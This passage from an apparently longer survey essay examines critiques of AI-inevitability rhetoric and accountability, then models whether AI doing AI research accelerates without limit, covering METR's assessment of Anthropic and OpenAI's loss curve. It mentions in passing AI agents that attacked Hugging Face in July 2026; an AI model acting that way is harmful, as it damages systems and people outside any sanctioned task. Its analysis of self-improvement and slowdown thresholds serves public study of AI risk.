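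Winner thought that people sleepwalk through such decisions rather than lie about them, accepting new machines without asking what way of life comes with them. He also thought that some technologies leave little choice once a society has adopted them. For example, a country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to guard them, so its real decision is whether to have the bombs.

### Sentences without people

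In 2009, when the public learned that Google kept records of people's searches, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time." Shoshana Zuboff, who studies the business of collecting personal data, objects in New Labor Forum that companies, not search engines, choose to keep the records, because they are worth money. Schmidt's generalization was also misleading, since Ixquick, a small Dutch search engine, had stopped recording its users' internet addresses that January.

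Emilio Barkett looked for the same habit in two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age," of about a thousand words, and a much longer one by Amodei on what AI could do for health, wealth and democracy. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found four moves in both:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts that people may live twice as long.
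- The writer makes AI the next step in a long history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to the "Intelligence Age."
- The writer mentions a risk and goes on as before.
- The writer makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay discusses revenue or investors, and "we" can mean humanity in one sentence and the company in the next.

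Barkett's sharpest example is Altman's three-word explanation of how AI got this far, "deep learning worked." Barkett calls this a passive construction, which it isn't, but it does leave out the people who bet on one method over its rivals and the investors who paid. Altman's next sentence, a longer version of the same explanation, mentions some of them when it ends with "we dedicated increasing resources to it." He also lists "human will" among the things that pave the way to the Intelligence Age. Amodei writes that humanity was heading toward democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency." Both essays are less deterministic than Barkett's summary, which says they treat human-level AI as historically inevitable. Barkett's point about "we" is stronger, since a reader can't tell who dedicated the resources.

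Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei, rivals with very different styles, would not have written such similar essays unless something about their companies' position pushed them to. A simpler explanation is that two people who work on the same technology and expect it to change everything will probably write similar things about it, much as two doctors might give the same warning about an epidemic. Barkett allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Barkett also offers no evidence about how readers respond, and does not say that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI.

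The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks even the term "artificial intelligence" hides people's role. In "There Is No A.I.," a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he described a language model as a form of social collaboration, because it recombines what huge numbers of people have written. He would like companies to trace an output to the people whose work influenced it most, so that those people could get credit and perhaps money. His advice to think of AI as a tool is less convincing now, because "tool" is an odd word for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people set those agents to work, and those people are just as easy to identify if we call the agents more than tools.

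Leaving people out of a sentence is often innocent. "Prices rose in March" names nobody because millions of shoppers and shopkeepers had a part in it and none of them decided it. One way to check whether a sentence hides a decision is to name the people involved and see whether they have a choice. Schmidt's sentence does hide one, because Google keeps the records and could delete them. "Superintelligence is coming" becomes "several companies are trying to build a superintelligence and expect to succeed." The second version is just as alarming, but it makes a listener want to ask the companies why they are doing it.

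### Present harm and future danger

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the fullest recent case that superintelligence is a distraction from present harms. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability," in which executives, investors, journalists and universities repeat a speculative scenario until it seems bound to happen. Meanwhile, handheld devices set the routes Amazon's warehouse workers walk and time their bathroom breaks, and moderators in poor countries look at images of child abuse all day so that software can learn to filter them. Musk once warned on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but O'Sullivan points out that Musk's own AI company has released between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air of Boxtown, a largely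 Black, working-class part of Memphis.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. According to Bender's summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and accuse them of treating suffering today as immaterial compared with vast numbers of simulated people in the future. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can test a system with a defined job, but nobody can say what passing a safety test would mean for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

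The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang saw a displacement of a different kind. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he considered the standard story of a superintelligence that pursues one goal, such as picking strawberries, until it has covered the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this describes a corporation that seeks growth at any cost. He found it ironic that technologists wanted to teach ethics to machines that did not exist when society had failed to teach it to companies that did. He suggested that friendly AI is simply more fun to think about than regulating an industry. (His comparison creates a difficulty for critics who want to hold executives responsible, because if a corporation really is a runaway machine, the people inside it may have little say either.)

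O'Sullivan's evidence that governments have followed this shift of attention is weak. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set special duties for the largest models, but President Trump had revoked it almost eleven months before the essay appeared. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, but much of that law concerns present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The Trump administration showed little interest in extinction and treated AI as a race with China, which suggests that a government can neglect warehouse workers without being distracted by predictions of superintelligence.

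Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) support this. They showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about others. It doesn't address O'Sullivan's complaint about money and careers, where a trade-off is more likely because foundations have limited budgets and a doctoral student can write only one thesis.

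O'Sullivan rightly says that his proposals, such as giving workers a say in how software manages them, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. But his complaint that superintelligence gets too much attention does depend on whether and how soon it arrives. A government office devoted to superintelligence is a strange priority if the technology is a century away, but probably too small if it is three years away. When O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025, he could contrast actual suffering with a danger that was still theoretical. That contrast was less clear after July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face did actual harm of a kind that people worried about superintelligence had predicted. The same inspections and incident reports could serve both those people and people concerned with present harms.

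### Who gets to decide

In May 2023, at a US Senate hearing on AI, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run an agency that regulated the industry. Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy asked whether anybody else was qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. Critics are thinking of exchanges like this when they say that people who predict an overwhelming technology gain authority over it.

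*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that witnesses and senators at the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings shared an assumption that AI is inevitable. Altman told the senators that his company could either release its technology gradually, so that people and institutions had time to adjust, or build something "super powerful" in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, suggested that nobody could limit existing technology, but he dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. People can evidently believe that AI is inevitable without believing in a singularity, and Dally's belief suited the commercial interests of Nvidia, which sells the chips.

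According to the study, this assumption persuaded Senator Richard Blumenthal that a pause was not feasible and that Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The claim about Congress fits poorly with his record. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced AI, and that people be able to sue companies whose models harm them. He had given up on preventing the technology but still wanted to govern it. This position is consistent and common, and critics often miss it when they treat every statement that AI is coming as giving up on control.

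Andrew Davis (2021) makes the broadest version of this charge in *Whose Singularity?*, arguing that the corporate pursuit of general AI helps to turn the business corporation into the highest authority in society, unaccountable to voters. O'Sullivan's example is OpenAI. Its nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but the board did not control the staff or the computers. Altman was back within five days because most of the employees had threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had offered to hire them.

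That episode is stronger evidence of the influence of money than of the influence of predictions, because Microsoft would have had the same leverage over a company that made antidepressants. Talk of inevitability gives people who aren't engineers a reason to stay out of the discussion. If the technology is coming anyway, the only questions left are technical ones for engineers. O'Sullivan replies that citizens can have an opinion on whether the police should use software to predict crime without understanding how a neural network learns, just as people who can't build an engine can debate where to put a road.

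He is right about questions of value, but some other questions need specialists. A jury of ordinary citizens cannot work out whether a model would help someone make a virus, though it can decide how much of that risk is acceptable once somebody trustworthy has measured it. Most of the people who know how to measure it work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. Amodei's proposal to let government testers block a training run would answer part of this charge by taking some authority away from executives, but the government would still have to find testers who are independent of the industry.

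### Blaming progress

On October 28, 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs. In the announcement, a senior executive called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said that the company needed to be leaner. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture, and not really about money or, for the moment, AI. He thought the company had too many layers of management. Most employees who read only the first message would have concluded that AI had caused the cuts.

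Chiang anticipated this use of AI in a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*. He compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which executives can hire to recommend layoffs they already want, so that they can say they are following expert advice. Even if AI makes a job unnecessary, a manager still decides whether to dismiss the person, retrain them or shorten everyone's working week. The critics argue that the manager should have to defend that decision, though it may well be a good one.

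Governments can do the same. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would join his cabinet and award public contracts, to keep corruption out of the process. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that if awarding a contract is purely mechanical, ordinary software can do it, and that if it takes judgment, officials who hand it to a chatbot are avoiding the work that voters elected them to do. Three months after the announcement, prosecutors accused the director of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders.

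Accidents show that blame can fall on a single worker rather than disappear. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driver whom Uber paid to watch the road had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

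So Weizenbaum exaggerated when he wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated." In Tempe, the person nearest the machine was held responsible and deserved some of the blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained in 1996 why others so seldom are. Many people work on any large program, software licenses disclaim liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is a convenient thing to blame. None of these obstacles is inevitable. Legislators can change what a license may disclaim, for example, and investigators can find out who disabled a brake.

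This is the best supported of the four charges, because anyone can check individual cases against memos, contracts and logs. It also has the least to do with superintelligence, since a manager can blame even a spreadsheet for a decision. The critics suspect that a general belief in unstoppable progress makes such excuses easier to accept, and psychologists have begun to test this.

### The comparison with religion

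Critics often say that belief in the singularity is a religion. Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers have pursued a Christian hope of salvation for a thousand years. Drago's essay against technological determinism, *Technocalvinism*, takes its title from a related comparison. Davis describes the singularity as a "secular salvation" in which people merge with machines to escape death. He compares its forecasters to Harold Camping, the American preacher who predicted that the world would end on May 21, 2011, and moved the date to October after the prediction failed.

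The comparison fits forecasters who keep postponing their dates, but not Kurzweil on the date that matters most to him, since he has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999. It is also a weak argument about whether the forecasts are true. Some preachers expected fire from the sky, but that is no evidence about whether an asteroid will hit Earth, and astronomers are right to keep looking for them.

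Religions usually say who will be saved, but Davis observes that Kurzweil and the billionaires who hope to live forever have not said who else would be allowed to, or by what criteria. Someone who is certain the machines are coming should find that question more urgent than a skeptic does.

### Determinism among the critics

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three camps imagine the future of AI. It examines one text from each: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of the extinction danger, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded to study the harm AI does now. The paper looks at how each text describes the future, society, science and people's power to change course.

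They found determinism in all three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats disaster as practically certain unless governments stop the work. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only road to prosperity. Gebru's institute explicitly opposes the idea that AI must develop in any particular way, yet expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities take power over research. In each camp's view, they write, the future is "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt that camp's remedy.

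That last condition matters more than they acknowledge. A doctor who tells a patient he will die without an operation is not a fatalist, because she is trying to get him to agree to it. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares warn of disaster to get a treaty, so they are not claiming that it is inevitable. Nor is Gebru's institute claiming that inequality is inevitable when it warns about it. The study shows that all three camps believe in a narrow choice and reject most of the options in between. This is a fair criticism, but narrowing a choice is different from denying that it exists. The finding is also based on three manifestos, and few people dwell on the alternatives when writing a manifesto.

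A more troubling sort of fatalism is some critics' claim that harm is so deeply rooted in the technology that regulation is futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev see this view in some of the scholarship on present harms. It would give legislators as good an excuse for not acting as belief in the singularity does.

### When a belief is convenient

O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe in superintelligence, rather than whether it is coming. Both questions matter, and answering one does not settle the other. A company that sells flood insurance benefits when people expect floods, whether or not a flood is coming. The company's interest is a good reason to get a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell insurance. On superintelligence, such opinions are available from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger,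 and from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty that would put the leading AI companies out of their main business.

People who think superintelligence might kill everyone have asked for licenses, inspectors, legal liability and outright prohibition, all of which would make executives answer for more than they do now. These demands also count against the claim that expecting superintelligence is a way to avoid accountability. O'Sullivan replies that executives who give such warnings seem indispensable as a result. But he also says that this role requires "minimal regulation," which doesn't fit Amodei, who has asked for more regulation.

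The charge still applies to the claim by Amodei and many of his competitors that stopping is infeasible. This wording leaves out the people who would keep going. The claim means that certain companies and governments would carry on if others stopped, and putting it that way lets us ask which ones, how anyone knows, and whether anybody has made them a serious offer.

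## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up without limit

Amodei and the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* want to be able to slow AI systems that help build their successors. If nobody slowed them, the pace of progress would depend mainly on how much each better AI system improves the next one. Progress keeps accelerating if each gain leads to a larger one, but if the gains shrink, it may still become very fast before it eventually levels off. Philosophers and economists argued about this for years with little data, and in 2026 outside researchers began to measure it inside an AI company.

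### Chalmers's three premises

Good gave his reasoning for an intelligence explosion in a sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued from three premises:

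1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can keep refining, as programmers refine a program, a better version of the method should produce AI+. Ordinary reproduction also makes human-level minds, but parents can't refine it to have much cleverer children.

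The third premise repeats Good's step, in which each machine designs a better one. Chalmers saw that this works only if a more intelligent designer is also proportionately better at designing intelligence. If each machine designs one that is 10 percent better than itself, then after fifty generations the newest is about 117 times as good as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, no machine will ever be even 22 percent better than the first.

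Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps the machines from using their abilities, such as war, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. He therefore concluded that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Someone can accept all three premises and still think people might stop it.

### Rising and falling returns

Economists turn Chalmers's point about proportion into an equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that these systems do all the research on their successors. Then

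dA/dt = cA^(1+d)

where c sets the initial pace and d measures the feedback. Better systems do more research, which speeds progress up, but they also have harder problems left to solve, which slows it down. If the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, d is positive and growth is hyperbolic. If the difficulty wins, d is negative. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. The table supposes that the first doubling takes a year.

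| d | Second doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | Under 8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | No end date |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 20 years | No end date |

Something has to interrupt the growth in the top row, as with any hyperbola, but the interruption may come too late to matter. A system that stalled after ten doublings would have become a thousand times as capable in less than six years. The bottom row has no explosion, but capability still grows about a millionfold in a century. So a negative d mainly gives people more time, and events could still happen faster than people can foresee them.

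To estimate d, researchers look at how other fields responded to extra effort. Let r be the number of times a technology's performance doubles, over the long run, when research effort doubles once. If discoveries come in proportion to research effort R, the growth rate of A is proportional to R/A^(1/r), because the work gets harder as A rises. When AI does the research, effort grows with A. Replacing R with A gives

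d = 1 − 1/r

An explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1. The top row of the table corresponds to an r of 1.25 and the bottom row to an r of 0.83, values that may be too close to distinguish using historical data.

### Whether good ideas run out

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth would be sustained. He argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that performance often rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs gained a roughly steady number of rating points each time their computing power doubled. An intelligence explosion requires growth to stay fast through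 many generations of machines, and Thorstad thinks its supporters have given far too little evidence for such a strong claim.

He is right about the burden of proof, but the chip example supports his opponents. Eighteenfold growth in researchers is a little more than four doublings, and transistor density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so r is about 5. If each doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers, chips would have improved faster and faster. That didn't happen because the researchers were people, and better chips don't produce more people. The chess example is also less damaging than it looks. Gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much useful research a system does.

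Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a different objection with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in "The Singularity Isn't Near," a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. Allen had founded an institute to study the brain, and found that the more his scientists learned about it, the more complicated it seemed. He called this the "complexity brake." He thought human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, which does not double on a regular schedule. Engineers got around this obstacle by training large networks without understanding them. The complexity brake may still slow work that depends on knowing why a system works, which probably includes making it safe, so safety could fall behind while other AI research keeps advancing.

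Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has published the most detailed estimates on the other side. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden considered AI systems that improve only their own software, on a fixed stock of chips. Their median estimate of the initial r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought such a process had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

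By the formula above, their range runs from a d of −1.5, where each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, to a d of about 0.7, where all the doublings fit into two and a half years. The median is only slightly on the side of an explosion. Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, and two colleagues had earlier made similar estimates for several kinds of software. Their figure for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8 before conversion to d, which is too low for an explosion.

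### Whether experiments hold AI back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips and time. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of thinking and programming and six months of waiting for experiments. An AI system that did all the thinking and programming instantly would cut the project to six months, doubling the pace. Even a more capable system could go no faster unless it found a way to run fewer experiments or use less computing time on each.

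Experiments are a large part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. It is unknown whether AI labor can replace that computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of its model, researchers and computing can largely replace each other, which permits an intelligence explosion. A second version accounts for useful experiments growing with the size of the best models. In that version, researchers and computing can't largely replace each other, which makes an explosion very hard to achieve.

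Davidson replies that with better software each experiment needs less computing, so the same chips can run more of them, and that a cleverer researcher needs fewer attempts. Both points are sound, but they apply only to some experiments. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but a few have strengths or faults that appear only at full size.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could end early, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be good at improving some parts of the process and useless at others. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, even the most capable AI can at most double its speed. Progress would be rapid until AI had used up such gains, then slow to the pace of the parts AI could not improve.

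### METR at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

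The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

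Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The published evidence is fairly good support for an acceleration, but readers largely have to trust METR that AI caused most of it.

Anthropic's acceleration has rival explanations. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast that year, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and was about the same size, so Anthropic may have been late in training its models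 to reason on a large scale. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, also connects the earlier acceleration with reasoning models. It found an acceleration in three of the four measures it checked. The exception was a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

METR knew of the timing problem and thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure refers to the pace in October 2026. The distinction is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it is in the material Anthropic removed.

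The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but disputes how much. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get much more done will also buy them more chips for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 times computing^0.45. If both inputs rise fourfold, progress is four times as fast, but the extra labor alone would have made it only about 2.1 times as fast. On this accounting, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. AI arguably deserves some credit for the chips too, since they were worth buying only because there were AI researchers to use them. Still, Tadepalli's division is more useful to someone who wants to slow the process, because governments can withhold chips.

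### How much faster the researchers are

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If half of the usual progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods, and the training runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding those methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments hasn't changed, labor has to increase ninefold (three squared). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

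Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is a surprisingly close match. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial shows how wrong such impressions can be, although the tools are much better now and today's programmers may not err in the same direction.

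The amount of code produced is no better a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported this summer that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa described two ways this increase could have happened. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast while researchers turned to other work, for an overall speed-up of 2.75 times. Or researchers might write only about four times as much code per hour but spend almost twice as many hours on it.

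In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic tried to measure the work more directly by having its own models rate how much of the company's research and development Claude led rather than assisted with. They estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A model may well be biased when judging whether another model was in charge, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

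Even complete automation would not determine the sign of d. A company could give every research task to AI and still see progress slow as the problems got harder, just as it could with human researchers.

### What a doubling implies

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September to calculate whether the feedback at AI companies was already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiplied three numbers:

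- Research effort and the efficiency of AI methods had both been tripling every year, so 1 percent more effort bought about 1 percent more efficiency.
- One extra point on the Epoch index had been raising research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.
- Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so each trip around the loop produces an improvement about 60 percent as large as the last. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement would have to be larger than the last, which would take a 15 percent rise in productivity for each point on the index.

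A loop of this strength can still speed things up a great deal. A gain of 1 percent comes back as 0.6 percent, then as 0.36 percent, and so on, and these add up to

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 percent

So a loop well below the threshold could eventually make methods improve two and a half times as fast as they would without it, without speeding them up any further after that. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is compatible with either such a loop or the early part of an explosion. The difference would be whether the pace levels off or keeps rising, which a single year of noisy scores can't show. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since late 2025 as roughly a straight line, which fits a one-time speedup better than a runaway. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

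The calculation also rests on weak data. The 9 percent figure is a rough inference from what engineers said about their productivity, and the economists think it has been rising. They have no data on how much the companies spend running AI on research. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration."

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

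In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of its report said the company might plausibly have passed that threshold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. At the start of November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say it had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had been observed to do.

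A company that is about to sell shares has a reason to sound as if it is moving fast. But Anthropic's public statement in August was too cautious, so salesmanship doesn't explain the whole sequence. The November statement is weaker evidence than METR's because it is a forecast, though the people who made it can see the unreleased data. Anthropic itself will also decide whether to build the models in that forecast.

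### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. A language model begins its training by learning to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model whose uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely continuations would, after a year, be choosing among about 98 at the old rate or about 86 at the new one.

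This is striking because extra computing normally reduces loss by smaller and smaller amounts. But the earlier rate may have been unusually low. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of new chips took effect at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If gw is right, the curve will flatten when the backlog runs out, and another year of data should show whether it does.

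Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has now found the reverse at OpenAI, where loss has broken sharply from its old trend but two capability indices have not. METR suspects the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

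OpenAI proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. A company held to a limit on loss could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. How fast AI appears to advance therefore depends on which stage of training one measures, and no single curve can represent A in the equation.

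### Slow institutions

Some skeptics accept the acceleration but doubt that its effects will come as quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, because hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work before a new ability makes much difference. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proving a theorem, and open-ended ones.

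Cunningham and colleagues' equations allow for a similar outcome. The loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve AI. If progress in them does not carry over to other work, AI could become superhuman at making AI while the economy hardly changed. METR's finding is consistent with this, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

Slow adoption by institutions is a good reason not to expect the world to change as fast as benchmark scores improve. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a few companies that have already reorganized around AI. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from systems that can act without being adopted, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

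### The forecasts after November

METR's assessment changed many forecasts within days. In February, according to METR's *Notes*, Kwa had used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be almost completely automated around 2032. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think this will probably happen in 2027. Their milestone is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the well-known scenario "AI 2027," and they calculate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of that scenario.

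The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had also expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. On November 13 he announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to reach superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

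They are closer on the near future than those dates suggest, since even a one in five chance of such an event within about two years is cause for concern. They disagree mainly about how far success in mathematics applies to other work. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so a model can practice on millions of them. AI research is partly like this, because anyone can measure whether a new method lowers the loss. That supports Patel's forecast for AI researchers. His forecast for experts in every field has less support, because many of them wait years to learn whether they were right.

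Erdil and his Mechanize co-founders have argued that nobody can refuse full automation, but Erdil expects it to come slowly. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over its own research next year, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown." The 2026 measurements bear only on how fast AI speeds up its own research, which is a separate question from whether people can interrupt it. METR measured a company that was buying more chips and giving its models more of the work every month, and nobody has yet measured a company that had decided to stop.

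## Whether societies have given up technologies that offered large advantages

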